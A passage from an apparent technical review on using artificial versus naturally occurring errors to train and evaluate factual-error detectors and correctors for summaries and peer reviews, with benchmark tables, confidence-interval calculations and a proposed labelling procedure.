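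Developers may deliberately make wrong doses a larger share of the errors in a training set than they are in real summaries, because one wrong dose can do more harm than a hundred misspelled names. The set should also include correct rewrites, such as "0.5 g" for "500 mg", or the detector may learn to flag any dose that is written differently from the record.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for using artificial errors in HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts in English and Chinese. Across 14 language models, scores on HaluCheck correlated strongly with how well the models detected natural errors. Artificial errors can therefore help rank detectors, as they did with image captions.

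Training on HaluCheck was less successful. Two Qwen3 models trained on 5,000 pairs both improved on other HaluCheck examples. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents using tools. The English benchmark, HaluEval, also contains artificial errors, so a detector can evidently fail to transfer even between two sets of artificial errors.

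### Injected errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* is a more encouraging case. To make its training data, a language model inserted errors into reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A second check discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged. For the test, two experts compared 1,161 genuine reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors in 20 of the reviews.

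| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

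The last column can be calculated from the other two if the counts are of reviews, as the totals suggest. The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors, so about 93% of its flags were false alarms. A false-positive rate of 22.1% produced this many false alarms because 1,141 of the reviews were clean. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to be below 1.8%. In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 flags from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed a similarly small share as errors (11, or 5.5%).

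Such a detector can still save work, because an editor would check 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But Claude Opus 4.7, without any training on injected errors, flagged only 20 reviews and missed three errors. Which is better depends on how serious a missed error would be.

Twenty errors are too few to establish that the trained detector misses almost nothing. It found all 20, which gives its recall a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion from a small sample) of 84% to 100%. The same model found 19 without training, for an interval of 76% to 99%, so the test can't show that training raised recall. The drop from 337 false alarms to 252 is much better evidence that training helped.

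The false alarms also suggest that the correct examples in artificial data need to be as realistic as the errors. When the researchers tested a detector trained on ICLR reviews on injected errors in NeurIPS reviews, its precision and recall implied a false-positive rate of about 13%. On genuine reviews, the rate was 22.1%. One likely reason is that, to avoid starting from faulty text, the researchers had kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion. The clean examples therefore lacked much of what ordinary reviews contain. Some false alarms also occurred where a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

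The detector did not depend much on one model's writing style. It was trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, and when Mistral or Llama inserted the test errors, its F1 score fell by no more than about two points. All three models followed the same instructions, though, so they may have inserted similar kinds of errors.

Human reviewers, not summarizers, made the genuine errors. In the separate check, one reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimises a quantity it maximises. An editing program makes very similar errors, so this success may not extend to a summarizer that combines facts wrongly.

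### Artificial errors first, found errors second

Programs that correct summaries need wrong and right versions of the same text, and adding artificial errors to correct text supplies both. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) describes a corrector trained on corrupted reference summaries. The corrector fixed some real errors but missed many others. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used a language model to write more varied errors, and its corrector made the summaries of nine summarizers more consistent with their articles. That corrector also rewrote many summaries that were already correct, so the paper recommends running an error detector first on data such as CNN/DailyMail.

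Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CECOR*, added a second stage of training with false claims that they had not constructed. Their corrector, CECoR, revises claims that a reader can check only by combining several pieces of evidence. In the first stage, a language model breaks a correct claim into steps, puts an error into one step and reassembles the claim. For example, one correct claim is that José Echegaray, an engineer and mathematician, had a wider range of professions than the writer Graham Swift. Changing "wider" to "narrower" makes it false, but a corrector has to compare two biographies to detect the error. A filter then removes claims that are clumsy, need only one piece of evidence or don't contradict the evidence. Small Llama 3 models are trained to turn the remaining false claims back into the true ones.

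The second stage uses false claims from fact-checking datasets. Zhu and colleagues call these claims naturally occurring, although no summarizer made them. The training needs no corrected versions, because it rewards a rewrite for agreeing with the evidence, staying close to the original claim and reading fluently. GPT-4o mini served as the reward model. The table shows how three language models scored the corrections on HOVER, a dataset of such claims.

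| Corrector | Judge | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 3 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 1 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 1 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.58 |

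The larger corrector improved according to all three judges. But the gains were by far the largest according to GPT-4o mini, which had also supplied the rewards, and Gemini rated the smaller corrector slightly lower after the second stage. Part of the improvement therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o mini scores.

The test has another weakness, since Zhu and colleagues made its false claims with their own injection method. They also tested CECoR on FECDATA, a manually curated set of simpler false claims with corrections. There, the second stage raised the score GPT-4o mini gave the larger corrector from 0.49 to 0.94. But it lowered the corrector's word-pair overlap with the reference corrections from 0.71 to 0.50, which is below the 0.61 for returning the false claim unchanged. A good correction can use different words from the reference, but GPT-4o mini was the only judge on this test.

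Even if the gain is reliable, its cause is unclear, because the second stage introduced new claims and a new training method together, and no version used reinforcement learning on the constructed errors alone. But the quality of the artificial data did matter. Without the filter in stage one, the smaller corrector's final score from GPT-4o mini was 0.48 instead of 0.62, even though stage two was the same.

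### Mixing artificial and sampled errors

Apparently no published study of detectors for summaries has varied the ratio of artificial to sampled negatives in the training set while keeping the total number fixed. The results of *CLIFF* and of the self-play method suggest that the two kinds of error can complement each other, but they don't show which ratio to use.

Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization*, varied the kind of edit instead. They trained a summarizer on reference summaries and on edited copies. Each copy with a swapped name came with the instruction "generate a wrong summary", so the summarizer could learn from the errors without making them in normal use. They then used an NLI model to measure how many of the summarizer's sentences the article supported. Random swaps raised this score by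 1.3 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 on XSum, while swaps within a category, such as one person for another, raised it by 2.9 and 1.7.

More plausible errors thus seemed to help more. But Rajagopal and colleagues also replaced nouns with more general ones, such as "bus" with "vehicle", in edits that weren't meant to create errors. These edits raised the score by 3.2 and 1.0 points, so some of the benefit may come from more varied training text rather than from the errors.

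A direct experiment could train detectors on 10,000 negatives, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% are sampled errors and the rest are artificial, with the same documents and equally accurate labels throughout. It should also test adding artificial errors to the full set of sampled ones. This is closer to the choice developers face, because they don't have to give up real errors to use artificial ones.

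### A check on the training set

Until someone runs that experiment, a team can test its training set against the errors of the summarizer it wants to check or train. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but published work supports some of its steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Label a few hundred of the summarizer's errors | Published for the value of real labels, inference for the number |
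| 2. Compare the real and artificial error mixes | Published (Goyal and Durrett) |
| 3. Measure recall in each category on real errors | Published (Luo and colleagues), with intervals added here |
| 4. Choose the version of the detector on real errors | Published (Goyal and Durrett) |
| 5. Add negatives where recall is low | Mostly inference, with indirect support from Utama and colleagues |
| 6. Repeat when the summarizer changes | Inference from differences between summarizers |

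If a tenth of the summaries contain errors, annotators have to read about 3,000 to find 300 with errors. They should read a random sample rather than only the summaries that a detector has flagged. Otherwise, the sample leaves out every error the detector misses, and the detector's recall looks perfect. The random sample also includes about 2,700 correct summaries for measuring false alarms.

A few broad categories are enough for labelling errors. Li and colleagues had experts label the natural errors in their mathematical models only by major category, because the finer types were hard to tell apart consistently and one model could contain several errors that affected each other.

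The same annotators should then label a few hundred artificial negatives, shuffled in with the real errors so they don't know which are which. Their labels make it possible to compare the mix of error types in the two sets, and show how many artificial negatives contain no error. Reading the real errors can also reveal categories that nobody thought of. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of code completion, trained models on four kinds of artificial error and lists real mistakes that fit none of them, such as counting one step too many.

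The next table shows what an invented detector trained mostly on entity and circumstance errors might do with 300 real ones.

| Category | Share of artificial errors | Real errors | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 55% | 90 | 81 | 90% | 82–95% |
| Circumstance | 30% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Predicate | 13% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Discourse | 1% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
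| Unsupported addition | 1% | 90 | 45 | 50% | 40–60% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, in which n is the number of real errors in the category, p is the share caught, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For the discourse errors, n is 20 and p is 0.70. The formula becomes (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, which gives an interval of 48% to 85%. The detector may therefore miss anywhere from about one in seven discourse errors to about half of them. Its recall on predicate errors is also 70%, but there are twice as many of them, so the interval is narrower.

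Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side would take about 80 discourse errors. If discourse errors are as common as in this sample, annotators would have to find 1,200 errors of all kinds to collect that many. Searching for discourse errors directly, for example by reading summaries that contain "because" or "after", would take less work. The team should leave errors found this way out of the error mix, because the search would inflate the share of discourse errors. These errors may also be easier or harder than typical discourse errors.

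Unsupported additions are the more urgent problem in this example. They account for 45 of the 81 missed errors, and their whole interval lies far below the one for entity errors.

The team should use half of the labelled documents to choose the detector version and its threshold, based on balanced accuracy on real summaries, and report results on the other half. Each half would have only about 10 discourse errors, and catching 7 of 10 would give a confidence interval of 40% to 89%. The team therefore has to choose by the overall score rather than by results on small categories.

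A useful check before adding negatives is to test the detector on artificial errors from the category where it does poorly. If it catches those but misses the real ones, adding more of the same kind will probably not help, and the artificial errors need a different form. If the training set has hardly any errors in that category, as with the unsupported additions here, the obvious first step is to add some. Sampled additions would be the most realistic, but a language model can also write them.

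The team should then test every category again, because training can improve results on one kind of text and worsen them on another, as it did with HaluCheck. Some categories may hardly improve, as FactFT's results on coreference and discourse link errors suggest.

How soon to repeat the check depends on what has changed. Detectors trained on XSum labels performed better on summaries from a new summarizer than on CNN/DailyMail, so a new kind of document is probably a stronger reason to collect new labels than a minor update to the summarizer. But Belikova and Rykov warn that the rate and form of natural errors can vary substantially between models.

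With a reward model, the summarizer changes throughout training, so annotators also need to read summaries from partway through and from the end.
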